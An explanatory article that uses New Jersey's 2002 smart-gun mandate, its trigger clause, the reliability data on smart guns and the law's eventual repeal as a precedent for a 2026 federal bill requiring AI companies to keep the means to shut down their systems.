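# New Jersey's smart-gun mandate as a precedent for requiring shutdown controls in AI systems

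## What did New Jersey require in 2002, and why compare it with AI shutdown rules?

In December 2002 New Jersey became the first American state to enact a law requiring smart guns. A smart gun, or personalised handgun, has built-in technology meant to let only its owner or another authorised user fire it. The technology was still under development, so the requirement depended on a maker first putting such a gun on the market anywhere in the United States. That would start a countdown, after which New Jersey's dealers would have to stop selling ordinary handguns. The countdown never began, and in 2019 the state replaced the ban with a milder rule.

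The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. Like New Jersey's gun law, it would make companies include a way to disable their products. The gun law has also already been enacted and repealed, so there is a record of what the industry did under it.

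New Jersey's statute was a technology-forcing law, meaning one that requires a product or performance level not yet on the market in order to bring it about. Such a law can set a deadline for makers to meet, but New Jersey's main duty would take effect only when the product the state wanted had arrived. The part of a law that sets this condition is called the trigger clause. Lieu's bill would instead require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue the shutdown rule within 90 days of enactment, regardless of what is on the market by then.

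### The owner's lock and the outsider's switch

The comparison tends to treat two kinds of control as one. A smart gun's lock is an interlock, a built-in device that prevents a machine from operating unless a set condition holds. Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) were working on such a lock in 2002, and the Associated Press (2002) described how it would operate. The owner would practise-fire the weapon at a gun shop or police range while a microchip learned the owner's grip. From then on, sensors on the grip would identify whoever was holding the gun, and it would not fire for a stranger. The lock checks the user before the gun can fire and enforces the owner's wishes about who may use it, without anyone else having to watch or even know that someone has picked it up.

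An override lets someone stop or limit a system that is already working. Most AI proposals concern overrides, and they usually give the power to a third party, meaning anyone other than the user, such as the maker, a service provider or a government. Under Lieu's bill, a company would have to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether. The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a listed incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration, but the order would stand in the meantime. Users would be notified where practicable but would have no say in the decision.

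The two devices also have opposite defaults. A smart gun stays locked until it recognises its user, so the lock has to work every time the owner wants to shoot, and an owner who practises will soon learn whether it does. An AI system with an override runs normally until someone intervenes. The override may go unused for years, and unless the company tests it, nobody will know whether it still works.

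Some of the bill's provisions look like a lock at first, such as suspending an account, which limits who may use the system much as a fingerprint reader limits who may fire a gun. But the company or the Secretary chooses which account to suspend, whereas a smart gun's owner chooses its authorised users.

A gun could also have an override. David Kopel (2014), in *Brady Center lawsuit to use “smart” gun mandate to trigger handgun ban*, noted that the German maker Armatix had filed for a patent on a remote "kill switch" that would let anyone with access to it disable a gun without the owner's consent, even by satellite. Kopel, research director of the Independence Institute in Denver and an opponent of the mandate, considered this a reliability problem that ordinary guns do not have. New Jersey's definition of a smart gun includes "remote control" among the permitted technologies, but the legislature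 listed it as one way of identifying users, and the statute did not require makers to give the police or anyone else the power to turn a gun off.

Anyone who uses New Jersey as a precedent for AI has to be clear about which part of the case they are relying on. The trigger clause would have worked the same way no matter who controlled the switch, so its lessons should apply fairly well to AI. Gun owners' worries about a lock that fails to recognize them are a weaker guide to how people will feel about a switch that someone else controls.

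### The purpose and the definition

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the sale of handguns* (chapter 130 of the state's laws of 2002) opens with findings about the state's record on gun safety. New Jersey had been the first state to make dealers include a trigger lock or a locked container with every handgun. It also claimed to be the first to set aside money in its annual budget exclusively for personalised handgun technology. It allocated $1,000,000, one-fifth of what the federal government allocated in the same year. The legislature then declared that it aimed at "fostering the development of personalized handguns by firearms manufacturers" and would do so by barring dealers from selling any other type of handgun after a set period.

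The product was still far off. According to the Associated Press, the gunmaker Smith & Wesson had spent $5 million on development since 1993 and had won a $1.7 million federal grant. The NJIT team thought it could produce a viable prototype in about two years with another $4 million to $5 million, which nobody had yet approved. "It is not yet a proven technology," said NJIT's Donald Sebastian. When Governor James McGreevey signed the bill, he compared it with the safety rules for cars and toys. Opponents said it made little sense to legislate about a technology that did not exist.

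Under section 5 of the act, a handgun had to meet several conditions to count as personalised:

- The maker had to build the technology into the design "as part of its original manufacture", which left out locks that an owner adds later.
- The technology had to limit the gun's use automatically.
- A user could not be able to deactivate it readily.
- It had to work "so that it may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user".

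The legislature left the choice of technology open. It listed radio frequency tagging, touch memory, remote control, fingerprints and magnetic encoding as options, and allowed any other automatic system for identifying users.

A lock can fail by rejecting an authorised user (false rejection) or by accepting an unauthorised one (false acceptance). The legislature set no acceptable rate for either. Read literally, the phrase "may only be fired by" in the last condition allows no false acceptance, and New Jersey's Attorney General read it that way. In the *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014), the office rejected the Armatix iP1, a pistol that works only near a matching wristwatch, because anyone holding the pistol close enough to the watch could fire it.

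A separate sentence was meant to ensure that smart guns were as reliable as ordinary handguns. No model would count as personalised until the Attorney General had determined, "through testing or other reasonable means", that it met the reliability standards its manufacturer applied to its ordinary handguns. If the manufacturer had no such standards, the gun had to meet those "generally used in the industry".

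Kopel identified a gap in each half of the test. Armatix also made a version of its pistol without the lock, so it could set its own reliability standard as low as it liked. And there was no general industry standard for reliability, because the voluntary standards for firearms cover matters such as the pressure that ammunition may create in the firing chamber, but not how often a gun should fire when someone pulls the trigger. Kopel was writing as a critic, but the law's wording supports him on the first point. If he is right about the industry standards, the second gap would have mattered most for a start-up that made only smart guns. With no ordinary model of its own, it would have needed an industry benchmark that did not exist, and the Attorney General would have had to invent one.

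### The trigger clause

Section 2 of the act required the Attorney General to report to the Governor and the Legislature on whether personalised handguns were available for retail sale. The first report was due on the first day of the sixth month after the law took effect, which works out at 1 June 2003. If the handguns were not available, the Attorney General had to report again every six months until they were.

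The law counted personalised handguns as "available" once one maker had delivered "at least one production model" to one wholesale or retail dealer licensed or registered "in New Jersey or any other state". A production model had to come from a regular manufacturing process that made multiple copies, so a prototype or one-off did not qualify.

The delivery test was very easy to meet. Delivery to a wholesaler was enough, even if no shop displayed the gun and no customer bought it. The legislature set no minimum number of makers or models and no maximum price. A single model in one calibre could have triggered a ban on nearly every other handgun, even if it was too weak for some purposes and too expensive for most buyers. Neither the maker nor the dealer needed any connection with New Jersey. A small company that shipped its first pistols to a wholesaler in Idaho would have met the test for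 New Jersey's entire handgun trade, whether it wanted to or not.

As a safeguard, after the delivery, the countdown to the ban began only once the Attorney General had found and reported that the gun met the definition, including its reliability requirement. An Attorney General could therefore delay the ban by not reporting, and in May 2014 the Brady Center, a gun-control group, sued over this. According to Kopel, its complaint alleged that no Attorney General had ever issued the required reports, except perhaps one in 2003 that the office could no longer find.

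While the bill was still before the state Senate, NRA-ILA (2002), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected that the ban would remain even if the gun that triggered it later left the market. This was true of the enacted law. The State Police could remove a model from the list of approved guns, but the law had no provision for lifting the ban if the list became short or empty, and the six-monthly reports would have stopped once the Attorney General had found a smart gun available.

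### The list, the ban and the exemptions

On the first day of the 24th month after a positive report, the Attorney General had to direct the head of the State Police to list the personalised handguns that dealers could sell, by manufacturer, model and calibre. The State Police had six months to prepare the list and give it to dealers, and had to update it afterwards. Makers could apply to have a gun added, but the state could require them to hand over samples and pay for the testing, which might be a real cost for a small firm with one product.

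The ban would begin on the first day of the sixth month after the list reached dealers. From then on, no registered or licensed manufacturer, wholesaler or retailer, and no dealer's employee, could bring into the state, sell, offer for sale or transfer any handgun "unless it is a personalized handgun or an antique handgun". Section 6 made the same rule a condition of a retailer's licence, so a retailer who broke it could also lose the licence. It also excused dealers from supplying a trigger lock or locked case with a personalised handgun, evidently because the legislature regarded the built-in lock as a replacement for the external one.

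The ban applied only to the gun trade, so residents could still legally own ordinary handguns. It also exempted handguns intended solely for competitive matches under the Civilian Marksmanship Program, the International Olympic Committee or USA Shooting.

The most contested exemption let dealers keep supplying ordinary handguns to state and local police, to federal officers and employees whose duties require them to carry firearms, and to members of the armed forces and the National Guard. NRA-ILA asked why, if the technology was so smart, the one occupation that regularly carries guns should be exempt.

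The law required the state to set up a seven-member commission, mostly police and prosecutors, within 30 days of the list's delivery. The commission had to meet at least once a year to decide whether personalised handguns were fit for state and local officers, weighing the weapons' advantages and disadvantages and giving "due regard to the safety of law enforcement officers and others". If it approved them, the Attorney General could extend the mandate to those officers.

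Much of the objection still stands. The commission had no deadline for reaching a decision, and the Attorney General could have acted on a favourable one but would not have had to. The commission's remit did not cover federal officers or the military. Civilians would have come under the ban on a fixed timetable, protected only by the reliability condition in the definition, with no comparable body to judge whether the guns suited them.

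Anyone who knowingly violated the ban would commit a crime of the fourth degree, the lowest degree in New Jersey's criminal code. Under section 8, the state's listing of a gun would not guarantee that the gun was safe, and nobody could sue a public body or employee for damages over how they carried out the law. If an approved lock failed, the buyer would have had no claim against the state, even though the law had made guns with such locks almost the only new handguns in the shops.

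### Thirty months or three years?

Accounts of the law disagree about how much time it would have given dealers to comply. To see why, suppose a maker had delivered its first production smart gun to a dealer in Ohio on 10 March 2004, and the Attorney General had accepted it in the next regular report. The later dates would have depended on how fast the State Police worked, so the table gives the quickest and slowest timetables the statute allowed.

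| Step | Timing under the statute | Quickest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker delivers the gun to a dealer | Any time | 10 March 2004 | 10 March 2004 |
| Attorney General reports that smart guns are available | Next six-monthly report | 1 June 2004 | 1 June 2004 |
| Attorney General orders the list | First day of the 24th month after the report | 1 June 2006 | 1 June 2006 |
| State Police deliver the list to dealers | Within six months of the order | 1 June 2006 | 1 December 2006 |
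| Sales ban begins | First day of the sixth month after delivery of the list | 1 December 2006 | 1 June 2007 |

The delay is therefore 30 to 36 months from the Attorney General's report, plus the wait for that report. The wait is nearly three months in this example, but it would be close to six for a gun that reached a dealer just after a report, and longer if the Attorney General needed more time for testing. The ban would also start late if the State Police missed their deadline, because its starting date depended on when they delivered the list.

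Most published figures fall within this range of 30 months to three years. Kopel gave 30 months in 2014, but had given three years in *Smart Guns* (2003). The Associated Press and CBS News, in *Guns That Know Their Owners*, also reported three years at the time of the signing, as did NJIT in *Smart Gun Technology Works* in January 2005. Giffords, a gun-control organisation, gives two to three years, but the lower figure is six months too short.

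The starting point causes more confusion than the length. Kopel in 2003 and NJIT in 2005 counted from the gun's arrival on the market, which leaves out the Attorney General's report. The two news reports correctly counted from the Attorney General's decision but said it was about a "prototype", which could not set off the ban.

### Chronology, 2002 to 2026

- 23 December 2002: Governor McGreevey signs the law, which takes effect at once.
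- November 2014: the Attorney General reports that the Armatix iP1 does not meet the definition and that no qualifying smart gun is available.
- 16 July 2019: the state enacts the New Jersey Legislature's *Establishes commission to approve personalized handguns* (2019), which repeals the ban with effect from 1 February 2020 and will instead require each dealer to offer at least one smart gun once a new commission has approved a model.
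- 12 July 2023: the commission's performance standards are announced in the New Jersey Attorney General's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns* (2023); two months earlier, according to The Trace (2023), no maker had yet submitted a gun for review.
- June 2026: three personalised handguns are on sale in the United States, by the count in the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026).

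## How does a smart gun recognise its user, and how reliable is it?

A smart gun has one part that identifies the user and another that keeps the gun from firing until the user has been identified. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013) surveyed the work of 13 developers for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Justice. Some developers used a token, an object the owner carries, such as a ring or watch. Others used biometrics, which are measurements of the user's body or behaviour. The Armatix iP1 uses a token, while NJIT and Biofire, a newer company, chose biometrics.

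### Armatix: a radio watch

The iP1 is a .22-calibre pistol that comes with a wristwatch containing a small radio. Armatix set out the procedure in its instruction manual:

1. The owner puts the watch on the wrist of the shooting hand, enters a five-digit PIN and chooses how long the gun should stay active, from one to eight hours.
2. Squeezing the grip presses a switch in the back of the handle, and the pistol and watch exchange radio signals.
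3. If the matching watch is within 10 inches, a slight pull on the trigger readies the pistol and a green light comes on.
4. The owner then has 60 seconds to finish pulling the trigger. After that the pistol goes idle, and the owner must let go of the trigger and start again.

An electronically controlled mechanical block stops the pistol from firing until the watch's signal arrives. The block is on by default, so most electronic faults leave the gun locked. The gun will not fire if a battery is too low, if something obstructs the radio signal, or if the clocks in the pistol and watch no longer agree, which can happen after a battery change. An owner who loses the watch has to link a new one to the pistol using a separate ten-digit code. Armatix told buyers that the iP1 was for target shooting and "should not be relied upon for purposes of self-defense".

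The National Rifle Association (NRA) tested the pistol in May 2014 and published the results in its magazine, America's 1st Freedom, as *What's So Smart About This Gun?* (2014). Its testers needed at least seven button presses and about 12 seconds to start the pistol from cold. An owner can avoid that delay by activating the watch in advance, but only for eight hours at a time.

The iP1's lock responds to the watch, whoever is wearing it, which is why New Jersey's Attorney General rejected the gun in 2014. The manual gives the range as 10 inches, though Greene put it at 15. The range is a compromise, because a longer one makes it easier for the owner to shoot with the hand without the watch, but also for an attacker to fire a gun grabbed in a struggle.

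### NJIT: pressure on the grip

NJIT's prototype recognises its user by grip, so it needs no token. Its piezoelectric sensors produce a voltage that rises with the pressure on them. As the user starts to pull the trigger, software reads the pattern of pressure across the grip for about half a second and compares it with the stored patterns of authorised users. The idea came from research on handwriting at AT&T Bell Laboratories.

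A smart gun that takes half a second to recognise its user is slow. *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns*, published by the National Academy of Engineering in 2005, called for recognition within a quarter of a second.

Blocking the shot was also difficult. According to Greene, the prototypes that NJIT built with federal money from 2004 had no block and only showed a light for "authorised" or "not authorised". The team then added a solenoid, a coil that moves a metal part when current flows through it, but this drained a 9-volt battery in about 10 rounds. In 2009 the team replaced it with a spring made of Nitinol, an alloy that returns to a set shape when heated. NJIT reported that this version could fire more than 100 rounds per battery and had a standby time of 24 hours, so an owner who left it switched on in a bedside drawer would have had to change the battery every day.

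Greene did not record whether the prototype locked or could still fire when its battery died. A broken sensor would distort the pressure pattern, and an injured hand or an awkward hold might too. Any of these could make the gun reject its owner.

### Biofire: fingerprint and face

Biofire's 9 mm pistol checks for a fingerprint and a face when someone picks it up, and unlocks as soon as either matches. It stays unlocked until the user puts it down, so it doesn't have to recognise them again before each shot. According to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric ‘Smart Gun’ reaches pre-orders*, from July 2023, the gun can recognise up to five users, and the company claims its face recognition works well in the dark.

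The Maryland Handgun Roster Board, which decides which handguns dealers may sell in that state, explained in 2025 that the gun's electronics trigger each shot and do not do so for anyone they do not recognise. There is no mechanical block. Some board members worried that a skilled user could hack the electronics to bypass the lock or make the gun fire automatically.

Biofire says a battery charge lasts several months in average use. The electronics trigger every shot, so a flat battery should leave the gun unable to fire. If one sensor fails, the other can still unlock the gun.

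### Should a broken lock leave the gun live?

The National Academy of Engineering's committee said a police officer's gun should still fire if its electronics fail. A homeowner's gun could be designed either to fire or to lock in that case, depending on whether children might find it.

A gun that locks when its battery dies may be useless in an emergency, but one that can still fire gives no protection against a thief who removes the battery. New Jersey's 2002 definition excluded technology that a user could readily deactivate, so a gun that unlocked without its battery, as the committee recommended for police, would probably not have qualified for the state's list.

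Kodiak Industries, a Utah company, tried a compromise in its Intelligun, a pistol with a fingerprint lock. The gun locked when the power failed, but the owner could release it with a key. The key would help in an emergency only if it was within reach.

### False rejection and false acceptance

The false rejection rate is the share of attempts by authorised users that the lock wrongly refuses. The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts by unauthorised users that it wrongly allows. Neither rate covers problems that can stop any gun from firing, such as a jam or a faulty cartridge.

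With any given sensor and software, the designer of a biometric lock has to trade false rejections of the owner against false acceptances of strangers, because no two readings of the same person are identical. Suppose the software scores each reading from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the owner's stored pattern, and unlocks the gun at 70. The owner usually scores about 85 but gets 65 with a hurried grip, and one stranger happens to score 72. The gun will reject the owner's hurried grip and accept the stranger. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would accept the hurried grip but let in more strangers, while raising it to 75 would keep this stranger out but reject more of the owner's imperfect grips. A better sensor can reduce both errors by separating the owner's scores from strangers' scores.

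Developers set very different targets for false rejections and false acceptances. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, working with police officers' grips on a mock handgun, aimed for one false rejection in 10,000 attempts. They were willing to let one stranger in ten fire the gun, but still missed the target. Safe Gun Technology, a company in Georgia, aimed for 1% false rejection and 0.0001% false acceptance, or one stranger in a million. Greene noted that the company's figures came from a partner's use of the same fingerprint system in other products.

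The National Academy of Engineering's committee leaned towards the Dutch approach. It wanted false acceptance at 5% or lower, and false rejection even lower, as close to zero as possible. New Jersey's law, read literally, favoured the opposite trade-off, because a maker trying to rule out false acceptance with a biometric lock would have had to accept more false rejections.

### How much does a second attempt help?

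A lock with a false rejection rate of 1% will wrongly reject 100 of every 10,000 attempts by authorised users. If each error is independent of the last, a second attempt will fail in only 1% of those 100 cases, leaving one user locked out.

But the cause of an error often persists. NJIT's researchers explained in Scientific American that moisture can defeat one type of fingerprint sensor, and that dirt, paint or gloves can hide the print completely. A user rejected because of gloves will still be wearing them when trying again a second later. The table shows what happens to the 100 rejected users if they keep trying under the same conditions.

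| Cause of the 100 rejections | Still locked out after a second attempt | After a third |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, independent each time | 1 | 0.01 |
| Half chance, half gloves | About 50 | About 50 |
| All gloves or wet hands | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, nearly all the users who failed by chance are recognised on the second attempt, but none of the gloved users are. The same 1% failure rate can therefore leave one person or a hundred locked out after two attempts, depending on what causes the failures. A maker that publishes only the rate for a single attempt doesn't tell owners whether trying again is likely to work, which is what they most need to know in an emergency.

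A second kind of sensor can help when retrying the first does not, as when a face sensor recognises an owner whose gloves block the fingerprint sensor. If Biofire's two sensors each wrongly rejected 1% of attempts, and their errors were independent, both would fail only once in 10,000 attempts. But a second sensor also gives strangers another chance to be accepted. If each sensor accepted 5% of strangers, the committee's upper limit, nearly 10% would get past at least one. Retrying a single sensor carries a similar risk. Kodiak limited it by making the Intelligun shut down after three failed attempts until its administrator reset it, but that could also lock out an owner with wet hands.

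### The reliability figures

Most of the published figures come from people with a stake in the outcome. NJIT's highest figure comes from Donald Sebastian, who led its project. He gave it to WHYY, a Philadelphia public broadcaster, for *A Jersey mystery*, some time after the Newtown school shooting of December 2012. The lowest recognition figure comes from Kopel, an opponent of the mandate, who wrote in 2003 that NJIT had admitted it in 2001.

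| Design | Result | Date | Who reported it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fingerprint system | Worked 80% of the time | October 2001 | NJIT, according to Kopel | Not given |
| NJIT grip, 20 sensors | 90% reliability | December 2004 | Sebastian, at a police range | Not given |
| NJIT grip | Recognised about 97% of authorised users and rejected 98% of others | About 2008 | NJIT, in Greene | Small pool of subjects |
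| NJIT grip, 32 sensors | Recognition "upwards of 99 percent" | After December 2012 | Sebastian, in WHYY | Not given |
| iP1 | Met California's limit of six malfunctions in 600 rounds | January 2013 | Test laboratory, in Greene | Three sample pistols |
| iP1 | No malfunctions in 10 rounds | April 2013 | Federal contractor, in Greene | Visit to Armatix |
| iP1 | Nine shots at most without a misfire | May 2014 | NRA, in America's 1st Freedom | Shooting range, several brands of ammunition |
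| Biofire prototype | Failed to fire twice | April 2023 | Biometric Update | Demonstration for Reuters |

In the first four rows, the 80% figure is for fingerprint recognition and the later figures are for grip recognition, so they can't be read as steady progress from 80% to 99%. Kopel's wording also leaves unclear whether the fingerprint system was NJIT's own or simply the best one available. The 97% figure is more informative than the 99% because NJIT gave the other error rate with it. Together they imply 3% false rejection and 2% false acceptance. False acceptance was therefore within the National Academy of Engineering's limit, but the committee wanted false rejection to be the lower of the two rates, and it was the higher. Greene thought that grip recognition needed independent research on a more representative group. NJIT's own goal for its next version was one failure "to feed, fire,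 or recognize" in 1,000, about a thirtieth of the 3% failure rate for recognition alone.

Small trials can also make a lock look better than it is. A gun with a 10% chance of failing on each shot would still fire 10 rounds without a failure about 35% of the time. The gunmaker FN Manufacturing, which built a pistol unlocked by a radio ring, wanted the pistol to recognise authorised users 99.95% of the time, and reported no errors in 150 recognition tests. A lock with a 1% error rate, 20 times the target rate, would have about a 22% chance of completing 150 tests without an error.

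The two larger results for the iP1 are hard to reconcile. California's limit is equivalent to one malfunction per 100 rounds, whereas some of the NRA's shooters had three or four misfires in a single ten-round magazine. Neither test measured the lock's reliability separately. California's tests covered firing, dropping and the manual safety catch, but not recognition. The NRA ruled out the brand of ammunition, but a failed radio link, a dirty gun or a mechanical fault could have caused the misfires. Its test is evidence that at least one iP1 worked badly, but it does not give a false rejection rate.

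Even less is known about the reliability of Biofire's gun. The company had released no failure rates by July 2023, though it promised to give customers the figures before they made their final payments. When the Maryland Handgun Roster Board later asked for third-party tests of reliability and resistance to hacking, Biofire was unable or unwilling to provide them. The board approved the gun as meeting the state's handgun rules, but did not judge how well the recognition worked. In its 2026 report, the board said it knew of no public study of any smart gun since Greene's, and Greene had found no public data demonstrating the overall reliability of such guns.

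False acceptance has had less attention than false rejection, although the lock is meant to stop unauthorised people from firing the gun. A mechanical fault can cause it. One of FN's prototypes began to fire for an unauthorised tester after 600 rounds because a screw had come loose inside. OutdoorHub's *This is Why Smart Guns Aren’t Ready for Prime Time* (2017) reports that a hacker known as Plore publicly defeated the iP1's lock that year. The Maryland board also warned that owners who trust the lock may become careless about storage. Armatix had told customers to keep the iP1 unloaded and locked away.

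### Could a third party switch off the iP1?

The NRA's magazine *America's 1st Freedom* returned to its test in *We Test The Armatix iP1, The Not-So-Smart Gun* (2015) and asked why the pistol had a "kill switch" that let third parties disable it. The magazine cited Armatix's patent application and said the testers had confirmed the function at the range. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, repeated the claim in *"Smart Guns," Dumb Policy* (2023).

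The list of functions in Armatix's manual includes no remote shut-off by Armatix, the police or anyone else. The manual describes two ways to turn the pistol off, either by pressing a button on the watch or by letting the timer run out. The only wireless link it describes is between the pistol and the watch, and updating the software required a USB tool.

Armatix's patents give the claim more support. *Safety device for weapons and method for securing weapons* (Dietel, Meyerle and Parhofer, 2010) described a transmitter that could authorise either a user or an "allowed area" for using the weapon. A shooting range could install one so that guns worked only on its premises, and whoever ran the range would then control them. The magazine's 2014 review also mentioned patent documents for satellite "kill" switches. But companies patent many ideas they never build. Armatix also made a storage system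 for police guns that could lock or release them all remotely, according to the NRA's *American Rifleman*, but that was a separate product.

The remaining evidence is the NRA's statement that its testers saw the function at work, but neither article describes what they saw. Someone wearing the watch could have turned the pistol off while another person was holding it, which would have looked to the shooter like a kill switch. On the available evidence, Armatix was interested in letting outsiders control guns, but the technical documents don't show that the iP1 as sold let a distant third party disable it.

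A nearby stranger with a jammer might still have been able to stop the Armatix pistol from firing, even if Armatix had built no override, because the pistol does not fire when its radio link is blocked. Biofire avoided this risk by leaving out Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS, but the lack of an outside override caused a different problem in Maryland. Police investigators often test-fire a gun to link it to a crime, and board members pointed out that Biofire's lock would prevent this. They argued that if the company could give the police a way round the lock, that would prove the lock could be bypassed.

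## Why did no smart gun reach New Jersey's shops?

By mid-2013 Armatix had the approvals it needed to sell the iP1 in all 50 states. It priced the pistol at $1,798, when many handguns cost about $600. It found a dealer in California and then another in Maryland, but each withdrew within days of its plans becoming public, and New Jersey's ban never took effect.

### Two dealers, February to May 2014

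*Smart guns: They're ready. Are we?* (Roger Parloff, Fortune, 2015) gives the fullest account. Belinda Padilla, who ran Armatix's American business, first partnered with James Mitchell, the owner of Oak Tree Gun Club, north of Los Angeles. She moved her office there and set up a range where customers could try the pistol. She said scores of them lined up the day after Thanksgiving in 2013, and nearly all asked to be told when it was in stock. It went on sale in mid-February 2014. The Washington Post reported this on 17 February and quoted Mitchell, who thought the gun could revolutionise the industry.

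Two or three days later, Armatix's signs were gone, the pistol was no longer on display and someone had painted over the range. The Portland Press Herald described a furious reaction from gun owners who feared that the technology would become compulsory. Mitchell's daughter then said that the club had never carried the gun. The Post responded with a photograph of the pistol apparently on sale, and Mitchell told Parloff that someone working for Armatix had put it in the cabinet for the picture. It is still unclear whether Oak Tree sold any iP1s, but this hardly mattered under New Jersey's law, which tested for delivery rather than sale.

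Padilla next approached Andy Raymond, co-owner of Engage Armament in Rockville, Maryland. Raymond sold assault-style rifles and hoped the iP1 would appeal to people he called "fence sitters", who were nervous about owning a gun. Word got out on 1 May 2014. Raymond later told CBS News, in *Is the U.S. ready for smart guns?* (2015), that he received about 2,000 phone calls and a similar number of emails in one day, all of them hostile. One person threatened to burn down the shop, and others threatened to kill him. He guarded the shop overnight and posted a video in which he abandoned the plan and apologised to the people of New Jersey. The Irish Times reported in *Maryland arms store drops plans to sell 'smart guns' after threats* that he was trying to protect his business. He told CBS the next year that he would "rather be shot by a smart gun than sell one", even if the gun became popular.

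Raymond thought the campaign had spread by itself, without direction from the gun lobby. An NRA spokesman told Parloff that none of the group's senior national officers had contacted Oak Tree, though he would not vouch for its 500 employees and 5 million members.

### The Brady lawsuit and the Attorney General's finding

The Brady gun-control group sued New Jersey's acting Attorney General, John Jay Hoffman, on 19 May 2014, according to the Associated Press (2014). Brady had already asked his office for the overdue reports on smart-gun availability. The office replied in March 2013 that, apart from the missing 2003 report, it had issued none up to 2012 and was still preparing one for 2013, Courthouse News Service reported. The lawsuit sought a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a legal duty. As Kopel noted, the complaint also alleged that the condition for the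 ban had already been met, because the Californian and Maryland dealers had each held the gun in inventory at least briefly.

If Brady was right, Raymond's decision not to sell the iP1 could not stop New Jersey's ban, because the gun had already been delivered. The ban would then depend on whether the iP1 counted as a personalised handgun.

In November 2014, Hoffman, New Jersey's acting Attorney General, decided that the iP1 pistol did not meet the mandate's definition of a smart gun. He accepted that its radio frequency tagging was a permitted technology, but found that nothing in the gun checks who is pulling the trigger once it is activated. A stranger could fire it by holding it near the owner's wrist, where the activating watch is worn, or by taking the watch by force. Because the design disqualified the gun, his office never considered its reliability.

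This reasoning seems to exclude every gun that relies on a token alone, since a thief can take a ring as easily as a watch. It is hard to see why the legislature would have listed radio tags if a gun unlocked by one could not qualify. The office might have answered that a tag combined with a fingerprint reader could still qualify. The finding came six months after both dealers had given up, and it meant that selling the iP1 would not start New Jersey's countdown.

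Brady dropped its case. According to Courthouse News Service, the group was pleased that the state had begun to obey its own law, even though the report's finding on the one gun at issue was unfavorable to Brady.

### Two attempts to repeal the ban

In the same month that Brady sued to enforce the law, its sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, by then majority leader of the state senate, offered to work for repeal if the NRA publicly agreed not to obstruct the technology. She said in MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* that the mandate had become an obstacle to smart guns, "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do". She said the NRA never replied. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Death threats stop gun store from selling 'smart' gun. Why?* cited a Fox News report that Chris Cox, the NRA's legislative director, would be satisfied only with full repeal.

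The NRA might not have been able to keep its side of Weinberg's bargain. If Raymond was right that the callers had acted on their own, a promise from the NRA would not necessarily have stopped them. By November 2015, Weinberg herself did not expect the gun lobby to let smart guns go ahead, even after a complete repeal. She told CBS News that the people who threatened dealers, rather than the law, had stopped the technology.

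Weinberg's replacement bill, S3249, would have removed the ban and instead required each dealer to offer a smart gun within three years of one becoming available, according to New Jersey Senate Democrats (2016). The Senate passed it by 22 votes to 15 in December 2015, according to CBS News' *Gov. Christie Vetoes Bill Requiring NJ Retailers To Sell Smart Guns*. Governor Chris Christie, then seeking the Republican nomination for president, let it die unsigned on 19 January 2016 (a pocket veto). The NRA had also opposed the bill. NRA-ILA's *New Jersey Governor Chris Christie Vetoes Misguided "Smart Gun" Legislation* (2016) compared the stocking duty to making car dealers offer self-driving cars whether or not anyone wanted them. AmmoLand's *New Jersey Governor Christie's Smart Gun Veto Makes Perfect Sense* (2016) complained that Weinberg had ignored an existing bill for simple repeal.

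She tried again with S816, which the Senate passed 21 to 13 in February 2016 (Pico, *Personalized Handgun Law Backfires*). This time Christie issued a conditional veto, returning the bill with the changes he would accept. He "wholeheartedly" supported repealing the ban but struck out the stocking duty (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Senate Bill No. 816*). He argued that the duty would have forced dealers to buy smart guns regardless of demand and probably violated the U.S. Constitution's Commerce Clause, which governs interstate trade.

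By August 2016, the law's sponsor, the governor and the NRA all wanted the ban repealed. It remained law for three more years because they could not agree whether anything should replace it.

### The trigger clause made every first sale a threat

Under New Jersey's law, the first delivery of a smart gun anywhere could keep future buyers in New Jersey from getting ordinary handguns. Even gun owners with no objection to the technology therefore had a reason to stop it rather than ignore it. Kopel made a similar point about dealers to MPR News, asking who would want to sell a smart gun knowing that doing so would impose a handgun ban on another state.

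Much of what happened in 2014 supports this explanation. Parloff found that many of the angry posts about Oak Tree on Calguns, a website for Californian gun owners, mentioned the New Jersey law. Raymond addressed his apology to New Jersey. NRA-ILA said in December 2015 that gun owners had opposed the sales in California and Maryland because those sales would have triggered the law. The Senate Democrats, who were on Weinberg's side, described the same motive in their statement on her bill, which said opponents had blocked retail sales to keep the mandate from taking effect.

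The clause also gave gun makers a reason not to sell smart guns. Bryan Miller, who had helped lead the campaign for the law, told WHYY that gun companies knew how to make smart guns but refused to. He blamed a compromise he had supported, which delayed the mandate until smart guns were available. A company that sold many ordinary handguns could protect those sales in New Jersey by never launching a smart gun, as long as no other company launched one.

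However, the hostility seems to have continued after the Attorney General found that the iP1 did not qualify. In January 2015, two months after that finding, a gunsmith in Nebraska began selling the pistol online to other licensed dealers. He confirmed to Parloff that he had sold some, though the Maryland Handgun Roster Board believes that Armatix never sold the pistol in the United States. He would give only his first name, Doug, because he feared that people would try to ruin his business or perhaps threaten his life. His sales could no longer start the countdown unless a later Attorney General reversed the finding. Some opponents may not have heard of the finding, or may have thought that a successful iP1 would encourage a gun that did qualify. But Doug's caution suggests that the clause was not the only reason dealers had to be afraid.

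### The technology was not good enough

Scott Bach, who led the NRA's New Jersey affiliate, told WHYY that the law had failed because the technology did not exist. He argued that people buy handguns for self-defence, and that an owner's spouse might need to use the gun or the owner might have injured the hand that unlocks it. Larry Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, told Parloff that a gunshot produces a lot of energy and vibration, and that the solvents and lubricants guns need are "hell on electronics".

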